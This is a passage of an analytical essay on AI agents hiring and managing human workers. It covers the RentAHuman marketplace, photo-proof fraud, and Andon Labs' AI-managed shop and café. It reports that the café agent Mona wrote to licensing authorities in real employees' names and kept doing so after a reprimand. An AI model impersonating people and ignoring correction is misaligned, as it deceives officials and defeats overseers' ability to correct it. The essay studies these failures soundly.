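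An AI manager could be another such technology. It could keep every worker's record without an accountant, and it would not lose those records when the police arrested somebody. But the companies that carry the messages and payments would still keep their own copies, and so would the workers. An AI manager also would not solve the other half of Shapiro's problem, which is that a worker who needs to know the purpose to do the job well can repeat it to anyone, whether a colonel or a program explained it.

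## RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people

People did the recruiting in all three secret operations. Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to recruit workers themselves on RentAHuman, a website where people offer to do jobs for agents. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo developed it with Patricia Tani, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

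The requester, either a person using the website or a program connected to it, posts a job with a price, a place and the proof required, then picks an applicant. The worker does the job and sends in the proof, such as a photograph. According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the requester then reviews the proof and releases the payment, which the site has held in escrow.

Escrow lets the requester pay only for work it has seen evidence of, but each escrow payment covers a single job, so the requester can't use it to withhold money until the whole greenhouse has proved sound.

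The first listings were for very simple tasks. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes offers of $100 for holding a sign in a crowded place and $5 for photographs of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing", and a request to collect a package from a post office.

Workers signed up for RentAHuman much faster than jobs appeared. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* gives early figures of more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active AI agents, or about a thousand workers per agent. The site now claims more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile shows only that someone once signed up, so probably far fewer people would take a job.

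### Many applicants and few hires

On 20 February, about two weeks after the launch, Mehta and Deshkumar collected every public listing for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. They found 303 listings offering 12,049 places, because one listing can ask hundreds of people to do the same task. Requesters had posted 99 of the listings (32.7%) through channels meant for software. That isn't an exact count of listings from AI agents, since a person can use those channels and an AI can use the ordinary website. But one account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, which is fast for a person typing them by hand.

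The median price was $25 per worker. At that price, the 62 jobs the greenhouse needed under the best check would cost about $1,550 in fees. A real greenhouse would probably cost more, because most of these listings were for tasks people could do from home, and tasks like following an Instagram page are easier than digging a trench. Only a few listings required someone to be at a particular place (14 or about 25, since the paper's count and its percentage disagree).

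The median listing had 29 applications, so finding a willing person seems easy. But very few applicants were hired, and nearly all positions were still unfilled. Requesters had marked only 37 listings (12.2%) as completed.

The paper's totals conflict, so it is unclear how many places were empty. It reports that 0.8% of places were filled, but also that 295 of 12,049 were, which would be 2.4%. It also gives two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. Both fill rates are very low, but no conclusion should depend on any one of these numbers.

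Using the 12.2% as the workers' success rate in the greenhouse calculation would be a mistake, because the oldest listings had been up for only 15 days and more than half of all listings were still open. A few requests for huge numbers of people, such as 500 to follow an account on social media, also dominate the share of places filled, so it is weak evidence of whether someone who wants one carpenter can find one.

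Some requesters may never have meant to pay. Requesters closed 35 of the 37 completed listings without formally hiring anybody through them. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters were getting people to do the work as part of their application and then disappearing. One of them tested this by applying for a job that involved following an Instagram page. He followed it and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted his application or paid him.

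They conclude that the practice is probably widespread. One unpaid test is weak evidence for that, and a requester who changed his mind or hired somebody elsewhere would leave the same record. But under either explanation, the workers are not at fault. The February data shows how easily a requester can attract applicants, but almost nothing about how well the people hired do the work.

### Who is doing the hiring

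Three months later, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a larger set. Searches on 31 May returned 981 listings, of which 779 were real tasks and the rest were advertisements and the like. The site labelled the requester as human for 676 of the tasks, as an AI agent or bot for 72 and as "other" for 31.

Users or the platform choose these labels, and outsiders can't verify them. In February, 300 of the 303 listings had the "human" label, including all 99 that came through the software channels. The February figure of 32.7% counts listings by channel and the May figure of 9% counts them by label, so the drop doesn't show that AI agents were using the marketplace less.

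The 72 listings from AI agents or bots came from only 20 displayed names, and half of the listings came from a single name. A few enthusiasts could therefore account for most of the evidence about AI employers on the site. Liteplo told El País that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*).

By the end of May, requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks. YeckehZaare doesn't count these as failed work, because a cancelled advertisement doesn't show whether anyone had started the job. He studied what requesters asked for and had no access to what workers delivered.

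Rival sites were nearly empty. He found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans, which had four when he looked again in August. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns that the early findings about RentAHuman need repeating on other platforms before anyone generalises from them. That will be difficult while those platforms have almost no jobs.

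### Ten minutes in circles

One listing paid €9 for somebody to walk slowly in circles for ten minutes in the square in front of the city hall in Porto, Portugal, while recording a video. The worker had to be respectful and not block any entrances. Pérez Colomé reports that somebody did it. The listing gave no reason for the walk, and its purpose is still unclear.

This is good evidence that a requester can buy a single unexplained task. It cost only €9, though for ten minutes' work that is €54 an hour, assuming the worker lives next to the square. But the walk was very unlike a demanding project. Anyone can walk in circles, the video was enough to check the work, and no later step depended on the result. The worker also had little reason to ask what the walk was for, because it was odd but obviously harmless.

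It is not known whether an AI ordered the walk. The artist Peter Weiler arranged a similar job in Budapest himself. He wanted to try the site, so he paid $70 for someone to stand in a square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job".

The February listings include more useful jobs, such as seven from one automated system that asked people to phone an organisation and report back. In one of them, the worker had to call a public institution, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer at a web address beginning with 127.0.0.1, which always refers to the computer being used. Mehta and Deshkumar treat this address as a sign that software wrote the listing. It was also a mistake, because a worker who followed the instructions exactly would have sent the opening hours to their own computer.

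A mistake like this is fairly easy to discover, since the page won't load and the worker can complain. The missing gap between the greenhouse's glass and its frame would cause no trouble until the first hot day. But the page error is a real example of a program writing instructions for strangers without testing them, and better models should make fewer such mistakes.

Another requester, under the name "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell. The listing was in the first person ("I need a body") and specified the dimensions, the screw positions and the camera holes. It drew 31 applications. The requester, whether or not it was an AI agent, told applicants what they would be designing. A designer who knows that a hole is for a camera can ask which camera, and will probably notice if the hole is too small for the lens.

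### Working for an AI agent

The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises an account by Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter who spent two days trying to earn money on the site soon after it opened. He asked for only $5 an hour, but no AI agent contacted him. He then applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and got no reply.

An AI agent called Adi offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. Rogers disliked being managed this closely. Reading such messages takes a worker's time, even if sending them takes the AI no effort, and a worker who finds them unpleasant can stop answering.

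His third job was to put up flyers for 50 cents each. He took a taxi to collect them, and on the way his contact changed the meeting place. When he arrived, the flyers weren't ready and he was told to come back that afternoon. By the end of the second day he had earned nothing. He had done everything right, but the job failed because the materials were late. He also paid for the taxi himself, so the requester had no financial reason to organise things better next time.

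A job in March got further. An AI agent named Lobsty Klawfman hired Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a content creator in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to release a lobster into the sea for $270. The agent's operators told Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*, that it had chosen him from about 70 candidates and made almost all the decisions, though they had stepped in a few times to make sure the lobster would be well cared for.

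Alvarez knew exactly what the job was for. He rented a dinghy, released the lobster and posted pictures. The agent couldn't see pictures or video, so the people running it told it what he had sent. It then complained that the agreement was for video. When he sent video, the people running the agent noticed that it didn't show the moment of release, and they told the agent.

Many AI models can interpret pictures, so this AI's inability to do so was a fault of the setup and easy to fix. But it meant that people who knew the purpose of the job did the inspection for one lobster and one worker. It would be misleading to count the episode as an AI supervising a person by itself.

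Alvarez also said he had worked for two days and hadn't received any money. The agent's operators said they had sent it and blamed the site, which in their view "barely works for human users".

Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* cites a WIRED report that RentAHuman settles disputes by hand. That is manageable with a few hundred listings, but a project with thousands of jobs would produce many more disputes. Someone at the company would have to review each one and might reasonably ask what the job was for. If the requester wouldn't say, the reviewer could judge the work only against the wording of the listing.

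Neither study followed individual workers, so the number who return for a second job is unknown. This hardly matters for jobs like the walk in Porto, since a typical listing gets 29 applicants and any of them could do the work. For the greenhouse's eight skilled posts, a long queue of applicants would shorten the search for a replacement, but the new worker would still have to learn how hard she could press on the glass.

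### What a photograph can prove

An AI without a body has to judge most physical work from what the worker sends. YeckehZaare had people read all 779 tasks and record what each one required.

| What the listing asked for | All tasks | Requester labelled human | Requester labelled AI agent or bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% | 44.7% | 75.0% |
| A photograph | 37.1% | 35.1% | 56.9% |
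| Evidence of where the worker was | 10.7% | 11.7% | 2.8% |
| Work or evidence on separate occasions | 19.4% | 17.3% | 38.9% |

Requesters with an AI label asked for physical work and photographs more often, as one would expect from employers that can't go and look themselves. YeckehZaare treats these differences as unconfirmed because they come from so few names. Excluding the busiest name lowers the 38.9% in the last row to 8.3%.

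Of the 72 listings with an AI label, 54 involved acting in the physical world, but only two included a request for proof of the worker's location. Without such proof, a client can't be sure that a photograph of a closed shop shows the right one.

Workers can also fake photographs, and AI has made this much easier. Around the new year of 2026, Byrne Hobart, a writer in Austin, Texas, ordered food through DoorDash. By his account, the driver accepted the order, immediately marked it as delivered and submitted a picture of the food at his front door. *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) reports that the picture was AI-generated and that no food had arrived. DoorDash banned the driver and refunded Hobart.

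DoorDash asks for these pictures partly to prevent scams, as The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas* explains. It requires drivers to take them live at drop-off, according to SlashGear's *DoorDash Bans Driver Using AI Images To Fake Deliveries*. The fake still got through, but one case can't show how common such fakes are. A driver who cheats this way more than once or twice will probably lose his account.

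Fraud can also be much larger. In May 2025 a former DoorDash driver admitted in court that he and others had plotted to steal more than $2.5 million from the company by charging it for deliveries nobody made, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025). Because this was an organised conspiracy, it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary driver fakes a picture, but it shows that a large company with years of delivery records can pay for a great deal of work that nobody did.

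Hobart caught the fake picture in Austin because he knew what his own door looked like and was waiting for his dinner. The picture looked nothing like a real photograph of the door. An AI employer is less able to catch a fake, since it has usually never seen the place the picture is supposed to show.

Sometimes the next worker can do what Hobart did. If the telescope's tube never arrives, the driller will report it, however convincing the photograph of the parcel was. But the next worker can't expose a fake photograph of something already out of sight, such as a footing under concrete.

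Even a small amount of forgery would greatly reduce the chance of success. With workers who get each step right 80% of the time and a check that catches 90% of faults, the greenhouse had a 29% chance of success. If one in ten of the workers whose work is faulty sends a convincing fake, the check catches only 81% of faults, and the chance of a sound greenhouse falls to about 10%. The effect could be worse, because a worker who can fake the photograph has less reason to dig the trench.

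The AI could ask for more evidence, such as the "proof of presence" described in Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, a verified photo or location record that triggers payment automatically. This would have been useful against the driver in Austin, but much less so against the man who dug the footings to 20 centimetres instead of 45, because he was in the school garden with his phone and could have supplied the proof.

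Live video of the whole job would be harder to fake and would show the depth of the trench. Workers might object to it, though little evidence so far suggests that demands for proof put people off. Listings that asked for more proof got slightly fewer applications per place, but the difference disappeared when YeckehZaare accounted for how long each listing had been public. Applicants may still refuse when they find out what the filming involves, and his data can't show whether they do.

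*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that platforms need ways to authenticate workers' evidence without intrusive surveillance. It also recommends planting errors to test whether people supervising AI agents notice them. Researchers could test an AI employer the same way, by giving it photographs of good and bad footings, some of them fake, and counting how many of the bad ones it accepts. The measured detection rate could then replace the 90% in the greenhouse example.

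## A shop and a café managed by AI agents

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run, opened a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. An agent called Luna manages the shop, and one called Mona manages the café. Luna can use the shop's security cameras to check whether its workers have turned up, so it doesn't need photographs. The workers at both places know what the business is for and who manages them, so secrecy can't explain anything that went wrong.

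Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. That may be too harsh, but a company that benefits from attention has a reason to publicise its agents' funniest mistakes. The few counts that Andon Labs has published are therefore better evidence of how often such mistakes happen than the anecdotes are.

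### Painters from Yelp and an empty shop

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the AI agent Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. SFist (2026) reported that Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time.

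Luna also found painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and posted a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg story. Because painting a shop takes some skill, this is better evidence that an AI agent can buy physical work from strangers than the walk in Porto was. But a painter who walks into an empty shop can see that it is a shop, and will know roughly how its walls should look.

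Then Luna forgot to schedule anybody for opening day. Later it scheduled too few people for the busy weekend period and changed the rota only after discussing it with the team. Drawing up a rota is desk work, so neither mistake came from lacking a body. If an AI forgot to send builders to the greenhouse on the day the frame was due to go up, it would lose that day however good they were.

Luna can ask people for help. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, it claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and to ask "the Board" when a tool breaks or the right strategy is unclear. This is an AI's description of its own work, so it isn't independent evidence. Even if the description is accurate, Luna can ask for help only with problems it notices.

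### Late for 17 shifts out of 23

Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before it hired one of its workers. The handbook set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal for further lateness. The worker was then late for 17 of 23 shifts, including one when nobody else was working and the shop opened 68 minutes late.

TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the worker's 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The worker had also bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

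Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found the rule but proposed only a verbal warning. A researcher pointed out that the employee had already had several formal conversations and a written warning. Luna then went through the whole record and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

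Patience could explain some of this, but a patient manager would still know the rule and choose not to enforce it. Stan reports that Luna spent months giving the worker warnings and extra training. Many human managers would do the same, though Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner.

Luna and Mona were lenient with everyone. Andon Labs found earlier that they had approved all 26 requests for time off and had given no warnings for 27 late arrivals. The shop had to close for some of the absences Luna approved. The lack of warnings is hard to reconcile with those Stan describes, unless Luna gave them after Andon Labs had finished counting. One of the shop's workers told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had, and called his manager "a damn near non-entity".

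Luna had cameras and still recorded barely a third of the late arrivals, so hidden action wasn't the problem here. The greenhouse formula assumes that the AI rejects every fault its check reveals, so a camera raises the detection rate only if the manager acts on what it shows. If an AI acted on bad steps as rarely as Luna recorded lateness, and workers got 80% of steps right, the chance of a sound greenhouse would be about 1 in 1,800. This isn't a forecast, because an AI might well take a shallow footing more seriously than a late start.

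It is also unclear which model Luna was using when these failures happened. Stan names Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed names the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Petersson had said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that the company would switch models as better ones came out, so Stan may have repeated the name of the launch model. But TechFeed gets the year of the shop's opening wrong, so its report isn't reliable enough to resolve the question. If Luna was using Opus 4.8 by August, the upgrade hadn't stopped it from forgetting things.

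Andon Labs replayed the case three times on each of seven models. Four of them recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently, although OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. A better model seems likely to reach a firmer decision once somebody presents it with the case. The replays give less evidence about whether it would have opened the case by itself.

### 120 eggs and no stove

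Mona ran on Google's Gemini in May. It arranged the electricity and internet, obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It screened barista applicants and interviewed them by phone, rejecting those with doctorates because they had too little experience with coffee. It ended up with two baristas, whom it manages through the messaging service Slack.

Sweden's digital identity system, BankID, gave Mona more trouble. According to tportal's Croatian report *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, Mona signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices, simply because the supplier didn't ask for BankID. Mona also sent the police a sketch of the café's outdoor seating, although it had never seen the street. The police knew what the sketch was meant to show, so they could tell it was wrong and sent it back for changes.

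In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of what followed. When the baristas told Mona they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the Hall of Shame.

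Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas took sandwiches off the menu. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames these mistakes on the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer take it into account.

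Much of the money spent on the café went on one-time set-up costs, according to the Associated Press text in Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, which reports sales of more than $5,700 and less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000. Landymore is therefore unfair to Mona in blaming needless supplies for the loss of more than three quarters of the budget.

### What the baristas had to know

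These corrections drew on several kinds of knowledge, some of which workers would have had even if the project had been kept secret from them. Anyone standing in the room could see that there was no stove. A stranger told to put eggs in a high-speed oven might know that they can explode, even if he had no idea who would eat them.

The tomatoes are different because Mona's order itself was wrong, like the greenhouse drawing with no gap around the glass. Someone paid only to unload the 22.5 kilograms of tins would have stacked them and sent a photograph that matched the order. They would have noticed the mistake only if they knew the tomatoes were for fresh sandwiches. The baristas caught it because they make the sandwiches.

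The missing bread shows even more clearly what a secretive principal would lose. The baristas knew that a café can open without sandwiches, so they changed the menu and kept selling coffee. A worker hired to assemble "item 7" from bread and cheese could only have reported a failed job, because he wouldn't have known that the rest of the business could run without that item.

Knowing the purpose also seems to have made people care about things nobody asked them to watch. The shop worker who enjoyed his easy job was more worried about Luna's inability to make the shop profitable than about his colleague's dismissal. He is only one person, and his job may depend on the shop's survival. But a stranger paid $25 to deliver a box of candles would have no reason to think about whether the shop makes money.

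Even informed staff couldn't prevent every mistake, and they found out about the gloves and napkins only when the boxes arrived. Some corrections also didn't last. Mona had written to the alcohol licensing authorities in the names of Andon Labs employees, apparently expecting officials to take real people more seriously. After a reprimand it promised to stop, but it soon sent another message in a different colleague's name. An AI that repeats mistakes after being corrected needs informed people around it all the time.

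Human managers also order too much and forget things, and neither experiment included a human manager running the same business with the same budget. The mistake with the eggs is still hard to excuse, since a person who had been in the kitchen once would remember that it had no stove.

### How much money the shop lost

Luna had lost about $13,000 when Bloomberg reported on it in April, and by its own estimate the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. By August the shop had made sales but no profit. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) pointed readers to an SFGate reporter's account of visiting the shop, under a headline about a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

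Press figures for the shop's total loss differ. One is $62,000, while another shows the balance falling from $100,000 to $61,186, a drop of $38,814. The larger figure may be the remaining balance mistaken for the loss, since the two amounts are close. It could also include bills that didn't go through Luna's account.

There must be such bills, because rent and wages alone come to more than the $38,814 plus the shop's reported revenue of about $20,000. Five months' rent is $37,500, and two full-time workers on an assumed $20 an hour would earn about $35,000 over the same period. If the figures are from about September, Luna's account was probably down by about $39,000, while the shop as a whole had cost Andon Labs a good deal more.

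The losses are weak evidence about supervision, because a shop with punctual staff can still lose money by stocking goods that customers don't want. Luna ordered too many kinds of candles.

### What the manager's attention costs

If the attention of Karnofsky's tireless AI managers costs next to nothing, they can make up for poor judgement by checking everything several times.

So far, the agents' attention has been expensive relative to sales. Luna's use of its model reportedly cost about $20,000, roughly equal to the shop's revenue. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, Mona's token costs, the charges for the text its model reads and writes, matched or exceeded the café's takings.

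These comparisons make the agents look more expensive than they are, because the takings were so small. If nine customers spend $8 each, an invented figure, Mona's attention costs about $72 a day, much less than a human manager in Stockholm would earn. If Luna's $20,000 covers about six months, it comes to about $3,300 a month, probably also less than a shop manager's pay in San Francisco. So an AI manager is already fairly cheap, though its cost isn't negligible.

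AI management could be the greenhouse project's largest expense. At RentAHuman's median price, the 62 jobs came to about $1,550 in fees, and the project took about six months. Six months of management at Luna's rate would cost about 13 times as much as the workers. The greenhouse should need less attention than Luna's shop, which also involved dealing with suppliers, prices and social media. But the AI would have to inspect pictures of every step, and watching live video of the digging would take far more computation than handling a few Slack messages.

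If prices fell to a tenth of their current level, managing the greenhouse would cost $2,000, though employers might spend some of the saving on a better model with longer reasoning. For a project with a thousand workers and one manager per worker, Luna's rate would come to $3.3 million a month, and a tenth of that rate to $330,000. A well-funded principal could pay that. An AI that controlled its own computers, as in Karnofsky's scenario, would receive no bill, but it would have to divert computing power from other uses.

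Price is therefore a weak objection to the strategy, and it will probably get weaker.

### Twenty-one copies that agreed

Extra copies of the AI agent would solve some of the problems in the shop and the café. One copy could compare the timesheets with the handbook every Friday, though a calendar reminder might have been enough for that. Another could check each order against a list of the café's equipment, and would presumably have questioned whether the café could cook 120 eggs. These fixes are inexpensive, but somebody has to think of each one, and that usually happens after the mistake.

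Extra AI managers help much less when they all make the same mistake. After the dismissal, Luna looked for a replacement, and one applicant's record contained several warning signs. Luna interpreted the many job changes as broad experience and recommended hiring the person. Andon Labs replayed the decision 21 times across different models, and every run recommended hiring.

Andon Labs then reminded the models what the dismissed worker had done, and in 18 of the 21 runs they proposed checking references first. Luna couldn't reach any of the references. It gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring them, as did the models in 17 of the 21 replays. The applicant didn't get the job, because Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference.

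Nobody knows whether this applicant would have been a bad worker, so the AI's recommendation may have been right. The close agreement between runs is what matters for the reply about the low cost of attention. Even with different models, no run dissented until a person supplied a reason to be careful.

This would hurt an employer that depends on strangers more than it hurt Andon Labs. Such an employer would have to judge dozens of applicants, most of them from a written profile, with no one at hand to insist on a reference.

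An AI manager's tireless attention can also annoy workers. Mona often messages the baristas outside working hours, sometimes in the middle of the night, which is frowned on in Swedish workplaces. The baristas, who have steady jobs, have put up with it, but a gig worker like Rogers did not have to.

### Longer software tasks and a late worker

Evidence from 2026 may soon be out of date. METR tests AI models on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that each model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the figure was one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year. A later correction lowered recent figures by up to a fifth. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version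 of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Andon Labs' vending machines have also improved. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that its agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". They handled small tasks well, but none had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. In June 2026, Petersson told Fortune that the vending machine was running well and that simpler operations went better than complicated ones. Next year's version of Luna may not repeat mistakes such as forgetting opening day.

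But METR's figures can't be used to estimate how well a model would manage people. A software task starts with a clear request, and most of what the model needs is already on the computer. If the program is wrong, the model can run it, read the error message and try again a minute later. A shop manager who schedules too few staff for Saturday doesn't find out until Saturday, after customers have left. Workers, unlike programs, also react to how they are managed, and may start arriving later if nobody complains the first time.

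Meeting a 50% success threshold is useful in software when a failed attempt wastes little time or money and a test reveals the failure. But an AI that got each of the greenhouse's 50 instructions right only half the time would have no realistic chance of finishing, however cheaply it wrote them.

METR's measure also counts working time, which can be very different from the months over which a manager has to keep track of things. A person with the handbook and the timesheets could have decided what to do about the late worker in perhaps an hour. Recent models can complete much longer tasks than that, and Luna recommended dismissal after Andon Labs set it the task and corrected its first answer. But in an ordinary shop nobody sets the manager that task, and Luna had let months go by without starting it.
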